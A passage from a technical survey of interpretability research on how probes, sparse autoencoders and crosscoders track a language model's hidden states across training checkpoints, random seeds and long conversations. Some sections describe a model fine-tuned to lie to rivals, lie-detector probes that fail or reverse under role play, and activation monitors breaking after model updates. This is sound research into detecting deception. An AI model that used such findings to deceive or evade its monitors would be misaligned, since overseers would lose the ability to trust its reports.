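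As the post acknowledges, this doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, even though previous-token heads are active from the start. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a fuller account in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. In their simplified transformer, each word's hidden state approaches a fixed vector as the text goes on, with an error of at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of tokens so far. Further layers then move these vectors towards the shape of the graph. The proof assumes certain attention patterns, which cover more than 70% of the attention connections that the researchers found in real models.

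In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that copying and inference work side by side. They took the average hidden state in texts from a grid, subtracted the average in texts from a ring, and added a multiple of this difference to the model's hidden state in new ring texts. The predictions moved about 45% of the way towards the grid, while adding random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Something in the hidden state that distinguishes the two graphs therefore influences the output.

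Their argument against pure copying is weaker. They moved a hidden state from a grid text into a ring text, and the model then favoured grid steps that had never occurred in the ring text. But those steps had probably occurred in the long grid text that the hidden state came from, so copying could also explain this result. Their two measures of geometry also gave conflicting results. The ring became clearer in the plot as the text grew longer, but the normalised energy rose from 0.785 to 0.828, although a better fit should have lowered it.

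Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use the new layout for anything else. They reproduced the geometry in Google's Gemma 3 models and in OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They then put the walk in the user's message and asked the models to reply with the next word. The hidden states matched the layout as well as before, but the models often failed to give a valid word. In a harder task, the walk was followed by examples of a rule such as "two squares down". The models got about 40% right on the four-by-four grid, while some passed 75% when the prompt simply listed each word's coordinates. The words' hidden states also matched the grid less closely within the examples than during the walk.

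The energy thus detects a real change in the hidden states, but it poorly predicts what the model can do with that change. The change can also be temporary. In one test with words arranged on a line, OLMo 2's hidden states quickly took on the new layout but lost it much later in the text.

### Probes on a model that keeps training

The graph experiments rely mostly on averages and plots, but Dingeto tested probes directly, in a paper mainly about written explanations of hidden states. The paper does not name the model beside its results on drift, but the details suggest small transformers trained from scratch, with 8 layers and 256 numbers per hidden state. Their training data was 120,000 short stories built from a template with slots for a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. Dingeto read the hidden state at one fixed point in the middle of each story. The name, place and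 object came before that point, and the model had not yet reached the activity and ending. A probe that seemed to read the ending would therefore be wrong.

The frozen probes mentioned in the previous section collapsed within 1,500 steps in all three runs. Dingeto restored them in all nine cases with an affine map, fitted to about 7,000 pairs of hidden states, one from each model for the same input. The map needs no labels because it only has to match one set of hidden states to the other.

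Those nine cases appear to be the three outdated probes plus six pairings of separately trained models, in which a probe from one model had failed on another. The finding that rotation alone recovers about half of the loss comes from just three cases, only one of which involved continued training. In those three, nearly full recovery required stretching or tilting along 16 to 64 independent directions, and maps that changed only one or four directions recovered almost nothing. The affine map succeeded consistently, but the share of recovery due to rotation is a rough estimate. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports that realignment without labels also repaired all 111 cases that needed it in two larger, fine-tuned models, although the true change in those models is unknown.

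An affine map cannot restore lost information. Dingeto also produced this kind of loss, by training a model to move its hidden states towards reconstructions that lacked some of their detail. Newly fitted probes were then less accurate at every training strength Dingeto tried, even though the model predicted text as well as before.

In another experiment, Dingeto trained Pythia-160M with small additional classifiers that kept the presence of 64 chosen words easy to read from the hidden state, then removed the classifiers and trained the model on ordinary web text. At each checkpoint, Dingeto refitted probes to detect whether a word had occurred shortly before. Their score was the chance of ranking a case where the word had occurred above one where it had not, so guessing would score 0.5. For the chosen words, the score fell from 0.98–0.99 to 0.83–0.85 within 250 steps, and to 0.79–0.81 after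 2,000. A model that had never had the classifiers scored 0.77–0.80. For words outside the chosen set, the score stayed at about 0.80 throughout. In this single run, refitted probes detected a loss for the words whose classifiers had been removed and almost none for other words.

### When behaviour and hidden states change at different times

In a well-known early experiment, described in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network memorised its training examples, and much later it suddenly started to get new ones right, a pattern known as grokking. The researchers worked out that the finished network treats numbers as angles and adds them with trigonometric identities. They then measured this mechanism at earlier checkpoints and found that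 it had been growing well before the accuracy on new examples jumped.

Forgetting can run in the opposite order, with behaviour changing first. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on an artificial grammar. Each sequence begins as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. In the main version, every symbol has six interchangeable rules. No two symbols can produce the same pair, so the researchers can always work out which rules produced a sequence. After a million steps of pretraining, the researchers continued training on sequences that used only three of the six rules for each symbol.

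The model soon stopped using the deleted rules in the sequences it generated. Their share fell from half to nearly zero, starting with the rules closest to the tokens. For a long time, however, replacing a kept rule in the input with a deleted rule for the same symbol barely changed the hidden state, and the model could still use the altered input to predict what came next. The hidden states for the two versions of the input diverged only after orders of magnitude more training.

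A linear probe, refitted at each checkpoint, showed the same pattern. Luo and colleagues fitted it only on sequences with kept rules, then tested whether it could identify the right symbol when the input used a deleted rule. A high score therefore means that the model still represents kept and deleted rules in the same way. If the score is low, the model no longer does, but some information about the symbol could survive in another form.

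Retraining on the full grammar, tested with one seed, gives further evidence of real loss. When retraining began soon after the model had stopped generating the deleted rules, the model relearned those at the upper three levels faster than a new network learned them. When it began from the last checkpoint, the model relearned those at the lower three levels more slowly than a new network did. Relearning was already taking longer while the probe's accuracy was still close to 1, which shows a limit of the probe. The researchers attribute the slower relearning to the continuing suppression of the deleted rules, which made them ever less likely in the output.

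Why would the hidden states change at all, if the model has already stopped using the rules? Luo and colleagues blame random noise in the weight updates. Their optimiser, Adam, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. If the updates all go the same way, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they go back and forth at random, it moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance c is then

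t = c/η for a steady push, and t = (c/η)² for noise

Tripling the learning rate should make a change three times faster if a steady push causes it, and nine times faster if noise does. Across three learning rates, deleted rules disappeared from the output at the rates expected for a steady push, while the hidden states changed at the rates expected for noise.

When the researchers stopped penalising tokens to which the model already gave very low probability, the use of deleted rules levelled off, but the hidden states drifted as before. When they pulled the weights strongly enough back towards their pretrained values, the probe's accuracy stayed near 1, and the model still stopped generating the deleted rules. These interventions make the noise explanation more convincing than the learning-rate curves alone would.

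The timing did not hold in other models. Luo and colleagues pretrained another transformer on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. It stopped writing French well before step 100, and its hidden states for French began to deteriorate soon after that step. This evidence is less direct because the researchers could only compare hidden states for normal and shuffled French sentences. In Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open models for writing code, they found a similar delay only "in limited cases".

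### Forgetting in a model with known features

In the grammar experiment, researchers know which rules they deleted, but not which directions represent them. Masip and colleagues removed this uncertainty with a simplified model that receives the strength fᵢ of each feature as its input. The hidden state is the usual weighted sum of feature vectors φᵢ, and a readout w turns it into an output ŷ. For one training example with target y, gradient descent changes each feature vector to

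φᵢ − η(ŷ − y)fᵢw

Every active feature moves along the new task's readout, whether or not the task needs it. Inactive features stay where they are.

In the "maison" example, French lies along (1, 0) and the hidden state is (3, 1). The new task has the readout (0, 1) and a correct output of 0, but the model outputs 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the readout held fixed, one training step changes the French vector to (1, −0.3) and the unrelated feature's vector to (0, 0.9). The hidden state becomes (3, 0), which gives the correct output, but the French vector has turned by about 17 degrees and the unrelated one has lost a tenth of its length.

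Masip and colleagues trained the model on five tasks in a row. Forgetting was worst when all features were active in every task but each task needed only some of them. In that case, the feature vectors overlapped more and became shorter. When the tasks used separate features, the old features were largely preserved. Adding readouts made forgetting worse when the tasks shared features, and adding layers made it worse in both cases. With separate features, this was probably because the vectors had grown longer and the old readouts no longer matched them.

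Because the feature vectors are known, these measurements of overlap and length are exact. They explain how forgetting can happen, but they do not test a method for finding features. Masip and colleagues applied their crosscoder to a vision transformer that learned five pairs of image classes in turn. The true features of this model are unknown. The decoder directions of important features became shorter once training moved on to other tasks. They then rebuilt each task's classifier from the current decoder directions, which should restore accuracy if the features had only changed direction. This restored accuracy on the first task but barely helped on the others. They conclude that the features had mostly faded, although the result could also occur if the crosscoder had tracked the wrong features.

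## Repeated runs: whether a dictionary finds the same features twice

Masip and colleagues' crosscoder may have tracked the wrong features, and the same doubt applies to any learned dictionary. An SAE starts from random weights and its loss has many local minima, so two SAEs fitted to the same model can learn different features. Until researchers know how often this happens, they can't attribute a mismatch between the features found at two checkpoints to training.

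### How researchers match two dictionaries

The entries of a dictionary have no natural order, so researchers first have to pair them up. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compare decoder directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

cos(d, d′) = d·d′ / (‖d‖ ‖d′‖)

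The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Paulo and Belrose repeat this for the encoder vectors, which detect the features. They count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

As a small example, suppose runs A and B each learn three features of a hidden state with two numbers. Their decoder directions have these cosines:

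| | B1 (0.96, 0.28) | B2 (−0.6, 0.8) | B3 (0.6, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (1, 0) | 0.96 | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| A2 (0.8, 0.6) | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 (0, 1) | 0.28 | 0.80 | −0.80 |

Of the six possible pairings, the best joins A1 to B3, A2 to B1 and A3 to B2, for a total similarity of 2.34. The pairs containing A2 and A3 pass the threshold and the one containing A1 doesn't, so the overlap is two thirds. A1 points in almost the same direction as B1, but the algorithm pairs B1 with A2, only because A2 isn't close to any other B feature. A looser rule that lets several features match the same neighbour would count all three as shared.

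In real dictionaries the two rules rarely disagree, and Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same overlap with either. The threshold of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is strict in a space with thousands of dimensions because two random directions there are almost always close to a right angle.

### How much two runs agree

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on the output of one MLP layer in Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. The two shared 42% of their features. For a larger dictionary on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The share of features unique to one SAE fell only slowly as they added more runs. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

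Smaller dictionaries are much more repeatable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) fitted SAEs to a Google text-embedding model, which turns a whole text into a single vector, and found that agreement between seeds fell as the dictionary grew. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used a dictionary with only 15 entries to sort a reasoning model's sentences into types of reasoning step.

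| Study | Data for the dictionary | Entries | Features matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venhoff and colleagues | Sentence averages, 7B reasoning model | 15 | 93.3% |
| Peng and colleagues | Text embeddings | 512 | 91.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Text embeddings | 4,096 | 87.0% |
| Peng and colleagues | Text embeddings | 32,768 | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | MLP output, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% |
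| Paulo and Belrose | MLP output, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because Peng and colleagues matched just the decoder directions. The 15-entry dictionary's stability also comes with a loss of detail. It can show that a model has started checking its work more often, but it has no entry for anything as specific as French text.

Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap between runs for SAEs trained with the classic penalty on activation strength than for SAEs that keep the k largest entries. They warn that features in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, may line up across layers partly because every SAE started from the same seed, so the dictionaries began identical. Xu and colleagues start each checkpoint's SAE from the previous checkpoint's, which could hide instability in a similar way.

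Peng and colleagues draw a more optimistic conclusion from the same kind of data. In their theory, a model has a fixed set of true features, and an SAE of size m recovers the most common ones first. They prove that it recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the feature is active, T(m) is the sum of these shares for all features outside the m most common, and C is a constant. The proof assumes that every representation is exactly a sparse sum of feature directions. As the theory predicts, about 70% of the features in a 4,096-entry dictionary had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries, and common features were more likely to have one. If this carries over to hidden states, rare features are the least repeatable, and a feature that has only just begun to form may well be rare.

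Dictionary size can also make a feature seem to vanish. When Peng and colleagues embedded single words, one entry in their smallest dictionary detected 88–100% of words beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" or "as". In the 2,048-entry dictionary, the corresponding entry still detected the "ah" words but only 24–39% of the others, because those now had their own entries. A general entry for "a" returned in the largest dictionary. The embedding model was the same throughout. The effect disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed as many active entries per text as the largest.

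### Different features in the same subspace

A feature without a match may still describe something both runs found. Suppose run A has three features along the axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and run B has features along (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). No cosine between the two sets exceeds 0.67, so the overlap is zero if a match requires a higher cosine than that. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, and run B's directions are a rotation of run A's.

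In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their seed. They measured how often each feature reappeared, counting two features as the same if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These unstable features tended to respond to surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

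The unstable features of one run nevertheless occupied nearly the same subspace as those of another. To see how this could happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions and placed 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although the SAEs did find the plane itself. In GPT-2 the region is far less compact, with unstable features spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, compared with 80% for stable ones. Matching subspaces at two checkpoints are therefore evidence that the model still uses the same broad region, but they provide little evidence about any particular feature in it. The researchers also accept that some features may be unstable for other reasons.

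### Whether more data helps

More training data makes dictionaries more repeatable, up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the amount from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8%. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, the share of features that matched the reference rose from 2.2% with 5 million tokens to 28.9% with 50 million. For an SAE with the classic penalty, it rose from 28.4% to 47.3%.

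Reconstruction was already close to the reference at these sizes, so a good reconstruction score does not show that the features are repeatable. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching features have the same index in both dictionaries, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same weights. The true overlap between independent runs may therefore be even lower.

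Their theoretical analysis shows that even with unlimited data, two runs converge on the same features only if a single best dictionary exists and training finds it. A more repeatable dictionary isn't necessarily better. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, SAEs trained with the classic penalty had fewer unstable features than SAEs that keep the 64 largest entries (0.3% versus 9.8%), but they explained less of the variance in the hidden states (83% versus 89%).

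### A few very large activations

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found a more specific cause of instability. In many language models, a few numbers in the hidden states at certain tokens are far larger than all the others. These massive activations help give attention heads a default place to attend. In the middle layers of the ten models Delisle and Tan tested, massive activations put 70–99.9% of the variance along a single direction.

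An SAE can rebuild this direction in many ways. Suppose the direction is (1, 0). One feature along (1, 0) with strength 1 rebuilds it, but so do two features along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with strength 0.83, because their second components cancel. If an SAE limits only the number of active entries and is below that limit, its training doesn't favor the single feature, so different seeds give different combinations. The classic penalty is lower for the single feature, because the strengths add up to 1 instead of 1.67.

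The same cancellation distorts ablation. Removing one feature of the pair leaves (0.5, 0.67) or its mirror image, a large error in a direction unrelated to the original signal, so these features look very important. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features by ablation had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This is compatible with the finding that stable features matter more in general, because the features that split the dominant direction make up only about 1% of a dictionary. The two Gemma 2 models, where one direction dominates less, did not have this problem.

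To remedy this, Delisle and Tan subtract the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recur across seeds from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Over the whole dictionary, the share stayed between 44% and 68%, so most of the ordinary seed dependence remains.

Crosscoders can also learn different features when retrained with a new seed. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders on hidden states from Pythia-1.4B at step 71,000 and at the final checkpoint, and only 2.7% of the top 50 features recurred across seeds. Crosscoders trained on two identical copies of the same hidden states also scored 2.7%, so the low recurrence is not evidence that the model's features changed between checkpoints. Removing the dominant direction raised recurrence to 93.0% for the two checkpoints and 91.3% for the identical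 copies.

They also counted features whose decoder direction had nearly zero length at one of the two checkpoints. With the crosscoder penalty described earlier, 13.4% of features belonged only to step 71,000 when the penalty was weakest, and 0.15% did when it was three times as strong. Each setting was run only once. Crosscoders that kept a fixed number of entries had no such features. The identical copies never produced any, so these features do reflect some difference between the checkpoints, but the number of features training seems to have removed depends almost entirely on a crosscoder setting.

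### Features in untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether checking that features make sense can separate real features from artefacts. They fitted SAEs to trained Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to copies with random weights, and to the public checkpoints from step 0, before any learning. A language model then wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, and the researchers scored each explanation by how well a model could use it to pick out the tokens on which the feature was active.

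In many settings, especially in the larger models, features from random networks scored about as well as features from trained ones. The scores fell to near chance only when the researchers gave each occurrence of a token a new random vector. Otherwise, a random network receives the same vector each time a token appears and preserves much of that structure, so an SAE can find an entry that is active on "maison" and little else. That entry is easy to explain even though the network has learned nothing about French.

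Heap and colleagues found that the number of distinct tokens activating each feature grew with depth in trained models, while most features in random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They claim only that a high average score isn't evidence of learning, not that SAEs find nothing real in trained models.

Repeated runs distinguish trained from untrained models better than explanation scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues fitted SAEs to an untrained GPT-2, few features reappeared across seeds, although their explanations still scored well. A feature with a good explanation can also fail to reappear when the model is trained. One of Paulo and Belrose's runs had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with an explanation score of 0.865, but the other run had no counterpart.

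### Controls for a tracking study

A feature seems to have "emerged" between two checkpoints if it is missing at the first and present at the second, but seed dependence alone can produce this pattern. Suppose the model has had a feature all along, but each SAE has only a 50% chance of finding it. With one SAE per checkpoint, the feature will appear to emerge a quarter of the time, so 4,096 out of 16,384 such features would be false cases. If a study instead trains SAEs from five independent seeds per checkpoint, and counts a feature as emerging only when all five miss it at the first checkpoint and all five find it at the second, the chance falls to 1 in 1,024, which still leaves 16 false cases. A tracking study should therefore use several seeds at every checkpoint and report how often each feature appears. If it uses warm starts, it has to repeat the whole chain of SAEs from new seeds.

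A study that compares checkpoints should also report a same-checkpoint baseline, by matching two dictionaries of one checkpoint under the same rule. If 42% of features match within a checkpoint and 40% match between checkpoints, almost all of the apparent change comes from the tool. For a crosscoder, the equivalent is to supply the same checkpoint twice. One baseline may not be enough for a whole training run. Dictionaries of an untrained GPT-2 barely agree with each other, so agreement within a checkpoint probably rises as the model learns. More matches between later checkpoints could then mean that the dictionaries have become more repeatable, even if the model is changing as fast as before.

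The remaining control is to apply the same SAE settings and explanation method to an untrained model with the same architecture. If the untrained model yields as many nameable features as the first trained checkpoint, the checkpoint's count isn't evidence of learning.

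## Probes followed through conversations and long contexts

Unlike an SAE, a logistic probe with the usual penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so refitting it to the same data gives the same direction. But it can still mislead researchers if they fit it on one kind of text and apply it to another. Long conversations are a good way to test for this problem because the language model's weights stay fixed while every message changes the context.

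### The factuality margin

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, followed a probe through conversations with Gemma 3 27B, the largest Gemma 3 model. They used two kinds of yes/no question. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", have answers that no conversation should affect. Topic questions, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences), are about the subject of a particular conversation. The researchers balanced the questions by whether the factual answer was "yes" or "no", so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the word.

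For each question, they ran the model once with "Yes" filled in as its answer and once with "No", and recorded the hidden state at that word. They fitted a logistic probe to 90% of the generic questions, so that factual answers tended to score above zero and false answers below. They then placed questions after more and more of a conversation and applied the frozen probe. Their summary measure is the margin:

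margin = sum over all questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the false answer)

Suppose that before a conversation, the factual answer to the sound question scores 2 and the false one −3, a difference of 5. For the qualia question, where the study counts "no" as factual, the scores are 1 and −1, a difference of 2. The margin for the pair is the sum of these differences, 7. After a conversation about consciousness, the scores are 2 and −2 for the sound question and −1 and 2 for the qualia question. The differences are now 4 and −3, so the margin is still positive, at 1, even though the probe scores the false answer to the qualia question above the factual one. This is why Lampinen and colleagues report separate margins for generic and topic questions.

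The subtraction cancels the probe's offset b, so a conversation that lowered every score by 2 would leave the margin unchanged. This matters because the scores of all answers drifted towards "false" in one of the conversations. Stretching the hidden states still changes the margin, so its sign is easier to interpret than its size.

### Opposite day

The first version of the probe failed on a short script in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer, and the model then answers two questions wrongly. The probe's margin on held-out generic questions shrank after the announcement and was negative after the two wrong answers. A probe for ethical answers flipped in the same way.

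Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned which answer the model was supposed to give. In ordinary text, that is also the factual answer, because developers train chat models to answer truthfully. The researchers therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the probe's training data and still labeled them according to the facts. The model gave the factual answer to only 11.8% of these questions, so a probe that followed the model's answers would have been wrong on most of them.

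### What flipped and what did not

The researchers replayed two ready-made conversations to Gemma as if it had taken part in them. One, from earlier research, is about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. They included the second conversation partly because its questions have less ambiguous answers.

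The new probe's margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same in both conversations. The margin for topic questions turned negative in both, so the probe scored false answers above factual ones. The model's own answers changed along with it:

| Questions | Accuracy with no conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
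| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The margin on generic questions is stable partly because the researchers chose which layer to read based on good performance on such questions, including after the conversations under study. But the results were similar at every layer where a probe could detect factuality at all.

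The researchers also held a live conversation with Gemma, repeating the user's side of the consciousness script as closely as they could, and saw a similar flip. In another script, where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Science fiction stories had much less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved the margin, and one about a conscious language model that shared the tested model's name moved it somewhat more.

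The researchers also partly reversed the flip by adding a final exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the model criticises its earlier replies. The topic margin recovered a good deal but stayed below zero. The generic margin fell, but the model still answered 94.8% of the generic questions correctly, so a smaller margin doesn't always mean worse answers.

The 12B Gemma model showed a weaker flip, and the 4B model showed little reliable change, perhaps because the smallest model uses its context less. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B flipped on opposite day. The researchers couldn't use it for the consciousness conversation because it answered only 52.2% of those questions correctly to begin with.

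Steering gave mixed results. The researchers steered with a new direction, fitted at the token before the answer, which normally pushed the model towards "yes". After the chakra conversation, it instead made the model answer "no" to chakra questions more often. On the consciousness questions, it pushed the model towards "yes" both before and after the conversation. A steering vector that works in one long conversation may therefore have the opposite effect in another.

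### Did the truth move, or the speaker, or neither?

The flip could mean that the model's notion of truth changed, that the model was playing a role, or that the probe never measured truth. Lampinen and colleagues favour role play. A lasting change of view would not swing back and forth within one argument, and the weak effect of stories suggests that it matters whether the model appears to have made the claims itself. Role play is also consistent with the similar results for replayed and live conversations, since the model can take up a role from a script it did not write.

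But role-playing does not always reverse a truth probe's scores. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) instructed Llama 3.3 70B to be historical figures such as Darwin. They compared false statements the person would have believed, such as one about the luminiferous aether, with equally false ones the person would have rejected. The model adopted the identity in every test answer, but the probe scored the believed falsehoods only slightly higher than the others. Some kinds of fine-tuning widened this gap. The study that found a reversal in Gemma used a different model, different probe training data and texts of a different length, and any of these could explain why the results differ.

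Other work suggests that the direction itself depends on context, as the first explanation requires. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reported that even irrelevant context shifts sentences along supposed truth directions. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured the angle by which context changes the direction. For each statement, they subtracted the hidden state before a false completion from the one before a true completion, then compared the resulting vectors with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. Across four models, the angle between the two vectors was almost 90 degrees in early layers. It shrank in the middle layers but never reached zero, and it was larger when the passage contradicted what the model had learned than when the passage agreed with it.

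These angles are weaker evidence about truth than they seem. The prompts told the model to support or refute the statement, and the researchers used the facts only to decide which completion to label true. That choice of label can reverse both vectors together, which leaves the angle between them unchanged. The angle therefore measures how context changes the difference between supporting and refuting a statement, whether or not the model represents the statement as true.

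The third explanation is correct for some probes. *Represented but misread* (2026) describes one fitted to simple statements about which country a city is in. When the statements contained a negation, the probe ranked false ones above true ones in two base models (models with no chat training). It had apparently learned to detect whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". Probes fitted to the negated statements separated true from false perfectly.

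Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows how this kind of mistake can look like deception. In a simple game, a prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe fitted only on those games receives identical labels for both. With rivals they are always opposite, which gives an exact relation:

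AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B on the game until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, a probe fitted on ally games had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth in rival games. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 0.006 is an almost complete reversal. A probe fitted on both kinds of game scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, but it had about twice as much training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing the games. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may simply be detecting a copy of it.

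The same arithmetic applies to the chakra questions, all of which the model answered wrongly by the end of that conversation. Replacing "factual answer" in the margin formula with "the answer the model now gives" reverses the sign of every difference without changing its size, so a strongly negative margin for factuality is also a strongly positive margin for the model's current answers.

The probe is unlikely to merely follow the model's answers, because it learned to go against most of them in the opposite-day training data. But the opposite-day script states that its answers are false, while the character in the chakra conversation seems to mean what it says. A probe that measures what the current speaker sincerely claims would pass the opposite-day test and still flip in the chakra conversation. If this probe does that, the second and third explanations are both partly right, because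 the probe tracks a real change in the role but is mislabeled.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, who cite the Gemma conversations as a reason for concern, provide the closest test of this idea. They told three models to be characters such as flat-earthers, then filled in either a factual or a false answer under the same instructions. Several earlier probes did worse than chance at telling the two apart. In another test, the wrong answer to a sum followed a formatting instruction and the right answer broke it. Nearly all the earlier probes preferred the wrong answer, so they seem to respond to compliance.

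The researchers then trained their own probe on data that included questions with instructions to answer falsely, much like opposite day. With the characters' instructions in place, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B. On Gemma 3 27B, the model that Lampinen and colleagues used, its AUROC never fell below 0.900. The probe also ranked facts above a false belief that the prompt attributed privately to a character ("Nora believes 7 × 6 = 13"). A probe for the speaker's sincere views might not do this.

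All of these tests used a single question and answer. They show that a probe can track which statements are true while Gemma plays a role, but not that it would do so after a long conversation. Von Klinski and colleagues read the hidden state at the marker that ends the model's reply, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read it at the word "Yes" or "No".

Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a few conversations and concepts, because each conversation needed its own questions. They also note that asking a question may itself alter the role the model is playing. They did not identify the mechanism behind the flip, and because they read the hidden states after the answer, they couldn't test whether those states cause it. The steering experiment used a different position and direction, so it doesn't test this either.

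### Whether the information survives

A reversed probe still carries information. If it ranked every pair of answers the wrong way round, flipping its sign would make it rank every pair correctly. If the information could no longer be read along the probe's direction, the scores would be close together and the margin near zero, though another direction might still recover it.

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer to a trivia question was correct, then applied it unchanged after the user had replied. When the user argued for a wrong answer, the probe's AUROC on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.848 to 0.649. Tran also asked the model whether its current answer was true and measured the probability it gave to "true". This score, unlike the probe, was as informative after the argument (0.862) as before (0.852).

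The frozen probe's output seemed to track whether the model repeated its earlier answer. When the user just asked the question again and the model repeated a wrong answer, the probe's estimate that the answer was correct rose by 0.32 on average, on questions not used to train the probe. The rise was smaller in Llama 3 8B. The pattern did not replicate in four other models, so it is not a general rule about what such probes measure.

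A change of task can do as much damage as a change of conversation. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict how good a model's answers were, then tested them on other datasets. Their score is 1 if rejecting the answers with the worst predictions first works as well as possible, and 0 if it works no better than rejecting them at random. For one of the better probes on Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

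| Training data for the probe | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| A range of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| One dataset from a different task | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Linear probes fitted separately to each dataset still worked, so Stacey and colleagues conclude that the information remains and that its relation to the hidden states changes. A refitted probe may also have found a different cue, as the theory section explained. Part of the collapse on long answers comes from the scoring, which used an automatic measure of factual consistency. When a language model judged the answers instead, the score after training on a range of other datasets was 0.14.

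In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which the correct value changes during a dialogue. A user says that visual materials suit them best, later says they prefer reading, and then mentions that "visual" is out of date. When asked for the current preference, Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual". The researchers wanted to know whether the model had lost the new value or had failed to select it.

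They fitted a linear probe to the final hidden state before the answer to choose among 21 possible values, and tested it on dialogues it had not seen. When the model wrongly gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama. Probes fitted to shuffled labels assigned the current value 3.2–6.4%. After adjustment for prompt length, the scores were about 7% lower on these errors than on correct answers, so the probe could still read the current value, though slightly less well.

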